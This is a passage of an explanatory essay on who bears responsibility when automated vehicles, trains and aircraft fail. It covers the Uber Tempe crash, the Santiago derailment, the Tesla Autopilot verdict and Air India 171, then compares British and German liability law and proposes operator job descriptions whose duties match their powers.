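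Critics reply that the gap in responsibility is usually smaller than it looks. An engineer can know that software will make mistakes without predicting a particular one, and a manager can expect some operators to stop watching because Bainbridge and others have warned for decades that people do. Whoever decides that a tired person with two seconds to respond will be the only safeguard can be held responsible for that decision, even if nobody could have foreseen the crash.

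This reply works well when one person made the decision and knew the risk. It is weaker when 200 engineers each made a small, reasonable choice and the danger came from the combination. The company can still be responsible if it gave nobody the job of examining how those choices combined. Some accidents will still happen despite every reasonable precaution, and their victims need compensation even though nobody deserves punishment.

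### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driving seat could see the road and had a working brake. Tempe police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 13 metres short of Herzberg. According to the NTSB, the operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages.

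The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent needless braking. The operator got an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

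Uber had also designed the operator's job. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

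The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided in 2019 they had no basis to charge the company, which had settled privately with members of the victim's family. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' probation.

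Watching the road was the main part of the Uber operator's job, and she could have prevented the death, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone. But her failure was the one Uber had most reason to expect, and only she faced a criminal penalty.

### The Santiago de Compostela derailment

The driver of the Spanish express that derailed in 2013 knew the route and its 80 km/h curve. He had been talking to the train's conductor on a work phone for about 100 seconds as the train approached at nearly 200 km/h. At a typical braking rate, he needed to start slowing about 1.9 km before the curve. Without braking, the train would cover that distance in 33 seconds, so a lapse of half a minute could use up nearly all the distance he needed to slow down.

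Other people had decided to rely solely on the driver's memory at the curve. Early plans for the line extended the European train control system past the curve to Santiago. The railway later cut back that coverage, and switched the system off on these trains after technical faults. In 2011 a manager of drivers had warned in writing about the sudden drop in the speed limit. Within days of the derailment, the infrastructure company fitted beacons that made trains slow down for the curve, so the remedy was quick and easy to install.

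The driver stood trial with the infrastructure company's former head of traffic safety. At the end of the trial the public prosecutor dropped the case against the manager, but the victims' lawyers continued it, as Spanish law allows. In July 2024 the court convicted both men of 79 counts of homicide through gross professional negligence and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. It found that the driver had been inattentive and that the manager had failed to deal with the risk at the curve.

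This was a first court's ruling, and both men could appeal. Whatever higher courts decide about the evidence against the manager, the reasoning is a good model. The court treated failing to protect against a foreseeable lapse as a separate failure, and it did not use the manager's failure to excuse the driver.

One argument against prosecuting managers is that fear of prison may make them write less down. The 2011 warning existed because someone was willing to put it in an email. A law could reduce this problem by punishing managers who ignore a warning and protecting the people who send one.

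### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida bent down to pick up a phone. His Model S went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The crash and its legal aftermath appear in 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American site Electrek.

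The driver could have seen the junction if he had looked up. Tesla argued that he had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla contributed by designing a system that drivers could use on a road with junctions it could not handle, and that only weakly checked whether they were watching.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be $129 million and Tesla's total would fall from $243 million to $172 million. If it also counted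 the driver's share, the $200 million would already be within the limit.

The attorneys general argue that very large awards discourage useful innovation. That concern is fair if supervised automation prevents more crashes than it causes, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The argument for punitive damages is that most victims never win a case. Suppose a better attention check would cost a carmaker $100 million across its fleet and save ten lives. At $43 million a death, ten successful claims would cost $430 million, so the company would install the check. If only two families won, the claims would cost $86 million, and doing nothing would be cheaper.

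Dividing responsibility by percentage is also more accurate than blaming one party when either of two parties could have prevented a death. But the jury did not use a formula to reach 33%, and another jury might have chosen 10% or 60%.

### Air India 171 and the danger of early blame

In Tempe and Santiago, investigators had established what the operator did before any court decided how much it mattered. The argument over responsibility for Air India flight 171 began long before investigators had established what the pilots did. The Boeing 787 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

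The main official evidence is in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025). About three seconds after lift-off, the two engines' fuel switches went from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, and both engines lost power. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The report does not identify the speakers or quote them directly. The switches later went back to "run", and one engine had begun to recover, according to Ryan's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026).

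The bureau gave no cause. A pilot might have moved the switches deliberately or by mistake, or a fault might have moved them or produced a false signal. In 2018 the FAA had warned that the locking feature on similar switches could be disengaged. Air India had not carried out the inspections the FAA suggested, because they were optional. However, the aircraft's records showed no defect in the switches since 2023.

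Many people did not wait for more evidence. *Air India Crash Probe Enters Final Stages After Cockpit Recorder, Psychology Reviews* (Ganapavaram and Chaturvedi, 2026) reports American officials' early view that the recording supported the idea that the captain had cut off the fuel. According to aero.de's *Indien* (2026), the head of the FAA said in July 2025 that he was very confident the fuel control unit had no mechanical fault, and he also ruled out an accidental movement. These officials may have had evidence that the public did not, and they may turn out to be right, but readers could not check their reasoning and the captain could not respond to it.

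The captain's 91-year-old father says two investigators who visited him implied that his son had cut the fuel. He asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. In November 2025 the court said the preliminary report did not insinuate anything against the captain, according to The Standard's *Indias top court says Air India crash report does not insinuate anything*. One judge added that the bureau's inquiry was "not for apportioning blame on anyone", according to The Pioneer's *Deceased pilot of Ahmedabad plane crash not being blamed*.

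A government statement caused more confusion in July 2026, when a minister told parliament that Boeing had examined a fuel switch, including the notches that hold it in position, and found no abnormality. IANS, in *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026), reported this as a test of the crashed aircraft's switch, and aero.de also linked it to the crash. But the switch came from a different Boeing 787, as Eastern Eye's *India says no defect found in Air India Boeing 787 fuel switch* (2026) explains. The pilot of that aircraft had reported a possible fault on a flight from London to Bengaluru in February 2026. Boeing was still inspecting the rest of the aircraft's thrust control module.

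A working switch on one aircraft is weak evidence that a switch on another aircraft worked. Air India inspected its other 787s and found no problems, which is somewhat better evidence that such faults are rare. Even proof that the crashed aircraft's switches worked would not show who moved them, or why.

Pilots have objected to the suspicion of their colleagues. The Federation of Indian Pilots, which represents about 6,000 pilots, paid for ten runs in a Boeing 787 simulator. Chitra reports in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* that engineers interpreted the results as showing that the switches stayed in "run" for the first 11 seconds of the flight. On that account, the engines failed first and the crew touched the switches only to restart them.

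This simulator result contradicts the times recorded in the preliminary report and is weaker evidence than the recorder data. A simulator can show whether a sequence of events is consistent with its model of the aircraft, but not whether that sequence happened. The federation also has an interest in clearing the pilots. The result would still be a good reason for the bureau to explain how it knows that the recorded signals match the physical position of the switches.

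Early blame can damage an investigation. In a court filing of July 2026, the bureau said stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". Those witnesses may know about a pilot's health, or about maintenance and training, and investigators need their evidence whichever explanation is right. The bureau may have contributed to this by publishing a paraphrase of the most incriminating exchange without saying who spoke. Listing the explanations still open, with the evidence for and against each, would have left readers less to guess about.

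The bureau had expected a draft of its final report around October 2026. On 18 November the government told the court that the investigation was at its "fag end" and asked for a two-to-three-week adjournment (Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026). James (2026) reports in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* that the court will wait for the final report before deciding on the petitions. There is no official cause until investigators publish that report.

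Companies can make flying safer before anyone knows the cause of an accident. Air India could inspect its switches, and an airline can improve its support for pilots' mental health, without accusing a mechanic or a captain.

### Four legal designs and one fainting driver

Lawmakers can settle some questions of responsibility before a crash. Suppose a car with conditional automation is driving itself along a motorway and issues a takeover request as it approaches roadworks. Two seconds later the driver faints for the first time in his life. The car waits ten seconds, then brakes to a stop in its lane, and a motorcyclist hits it from behind and dies.

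| Legal design | Who could face punishment | Who pays the motorcyclist's family |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is always liable | The driver | The driver's insurer |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Probably not the driver; the regulator can penalise the company responsible for the system | The car's insurer, which can reclaim the money from the manufacturer if the car was at fault |
| German law | The driver only if at fault | The insurer of the vehicle's keeper |
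| The company is liable for its driverless fleet | The company | The company or its insurer |

Always holding the driver liable is simple and gives drivers a strong reason to stay ready. But it also punishes this driver for something he could neither foresee nor control. Criminal courts usually make an exception for a sudden loss of consciousness for this reason. The manufacturer chose the ten-second wait and the stop in a live lane but would pay nothing, so it would have little reason to design a safer stop.

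The British Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While an approved system is driving, that person cannot be guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving, but must still be sober and able to take over. This protection ends when the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out. The fainting driver would therefore lose it just before the car stops, but he would still have the ordinary defence that he was unconscious through no fault of his own.

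Under the Act, a company must take responsibility for each approved system, and the car must be able to deal safely with a driver who never responds. The company and the regulator would then have to decide whether stopping in a motorway lane is safe enough. An earlier British law, from 2018, makes the insurer pay victims of a car that was driving itself, so the motorcyclist's family would not have to prove that anyone was negligent, as the shop owners in *Mansfield v Weetabix* had to. The government plans to bring the whole regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027.

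The Act's weakness is that it draws a sharp line between self-driving and partial automation. With partial automation, the driver keeps full responsibility, even if the car does nearly all the driving and the dashboard looks much the same as in self-driving mode. A driver who wrongly believes the car is in that mode could lose the Act's complete protection without noticing and be charged with dangerous driving.

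German law has different rules for cars with a driver and cars without one. A driver may look away while the car drives itself but must take over without delay when the car signals for it or when something is obviously wrong. A driver who faints would not be at fault. The keeper of the vehicle, usually its owner, is liable for harm even when not at fault, up to a limit that is higher for automated driving.

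For driverless vehicles, a 2021 law created the "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor does not drive or have to watch each vehicle continuously. A vehicle that meets a problem it cannot solve must put itself in a safe state before contacting the supervisor. If the supervisor fainted at that moment, the vehicle would stay where it was until a colleague answered. This design matches the supervisor's duties to their powers fairly well, because it does not expect a remote person to prevent a collision within seconds, but it still relies on the vehicle detecting that it has a problem.

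Making a company liable for its driverless fleet goes further, because the company could not pass the blame to a customer. A passenger who fainted would face no legal consequences. The company also controls the software, maintenance, staffing and number of cars on the road, so it can act on what it learns from a crash. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

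But the company also holds most of the evidence. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise later admitted to giving federal regulators a report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. If companies are to be liable, the law must therefore also require them to preserve and hand over data. The British Act makes it a crime to give regulators false or incomplete safety information, and senior managers can be personally guilty.

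Of the four arrangements, the British one is best for cases where a driver faints, because the insurer pays the victim's family first and argues with the manufacturer afterwards. Company liability is the natural extension of this arrangement to vehicles with nobody at the controls.

### The duty to disclose and the duty to act

The answer changes if the driver had fainted twice in the previous month and told nobody. He would still have been unconscious when the motorcyclist died, but he would be at fault for his earlier decision to drive. Under English law, a driver who should have foreseen his collapse may be unable to use it as a defence.

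It is difficult to prove what a driver foresaw. On 22 December 2014, the driver of a refuse lorry in Glasgow lost consciousness, and the lorry killed six people. He had blacked out at the wheel of a bus in 2010 and had not told the licensing agency or his later employer. A public inquiry found that he had misled doctors about that blackout and that the deaths might not have happened if he had told the truth. Prosecutors did not charge him over the crash, because they did not think they could prove that he knew he was unfit to drive.

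A duty to disclose is easier to apply if it covers events instead of diagnoses. A driver may not know whether a blackout was a harmless faint or a sign of heart disease, but does know that it happened. The rule could require drivers to report any loss of consciousness and leave doctors to decide what it means. It will work only if drivers who report do not lose their income, because otherwise they would have the same reasons to hide blackouts that pilots have to hide depression. It would also be unfair to punish a driver for concealment if a manager had ignored or discouraged earlier reports.

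The company has a matching duty to act on what it knows. After the Sandilands tram accident, a jury acquitted the driver in 2023 of failing to take reasonable care for the safety of others on board. Transport for London and the company that ran the trams pleaded guilty to health and safety offences, and the court fined them £10 million and £4 million respectively. In the Tempe case, by contrast, the operator was convicted but the company was not.

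Monitoring equipment extends a company's duty, because alerts reveal dangers the company could previously claim not to know about. A company might therefore prefer to leave the data unopened, or to buy no cameras at all. The law can prevent this by judging companies on what a careful company would have known. Uber would then be equally responsible whether or not its managers watched the recordings.

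In Croydon's first figures, only about one driver a month had repeated fatigue events in a shift, so the company could follow up each case. If a company ignores alerts about repeated fatigue and the driver later crashes, most of the blame should move to the managers who received them.

### Writing a role in which duties match powers

Many disputes about blame begin with a job description that includes more than a person can do. A company can check a job description by writing each duty as a single sentence that states what the operator must notice, what to do about it and how quickly. It then lists the information, controls, authority, training and rest the operator needs to perform that duty, and names the manager who must provide them. If any of these is missing, the company has to provide it or rewrite the duty.

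| Duty as a company might write it | What is missing | A version the operator can carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road at all times and prevent collisions | Nobody can stay fully attentive for a whole shift | Watch the road for 30 minutes, then change places with a colleague. Brake for any hazard you see. The car's own emergency braking stays on. |
| Take over immediately whenever the car asks | The driver may be ill, or may need time to understand the situation | Stay awake and in your seat, and take over within the time allowed if you can. The car must reach a safe place by itself if you do not. |
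| Check and approve every manoeuvre of the remote fleet | The supervisor may have too many requests or a poor picture | Approve only what you can judge. Leave other vehicles stopped and pass the request to a colleague. Nobody may set a minimum number of approvals an hour. |
| Report for work fit to drive | Reporting an illness may cost the driver money | Report any blackout, new medicine or serious tiredness. The company keeps you on full pay while a doctor assesses it. |

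Each rewritten duty leaves some risk that the operator cannot control, such as a hazard that appears during a lapse of attention. The document should assign that risk to a named manager with the budget and authority to reduce it. Naming only "the company" is too vague, because after a crash each department can say that another was responsible. The manager's duties need the same check, since a safety manager who cannot stop a service or spend money may also become a crumple zone, blamed for failures they had no power to prevent.

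Operators should help write the document and should be able to refuse a shift without penalty if anything it lists is missing. After an accident, investigators can use it to compare what the operator was supposed to have with what was in the vehicle.

The company also has to review the role whenever it changes the equipment or the crew. If Uber had worked this way when it cut its test crews to one person, a manager would have had to sign a statement that a lone operator would watch the road for a whole night shift with the car's emergency braking switched off.
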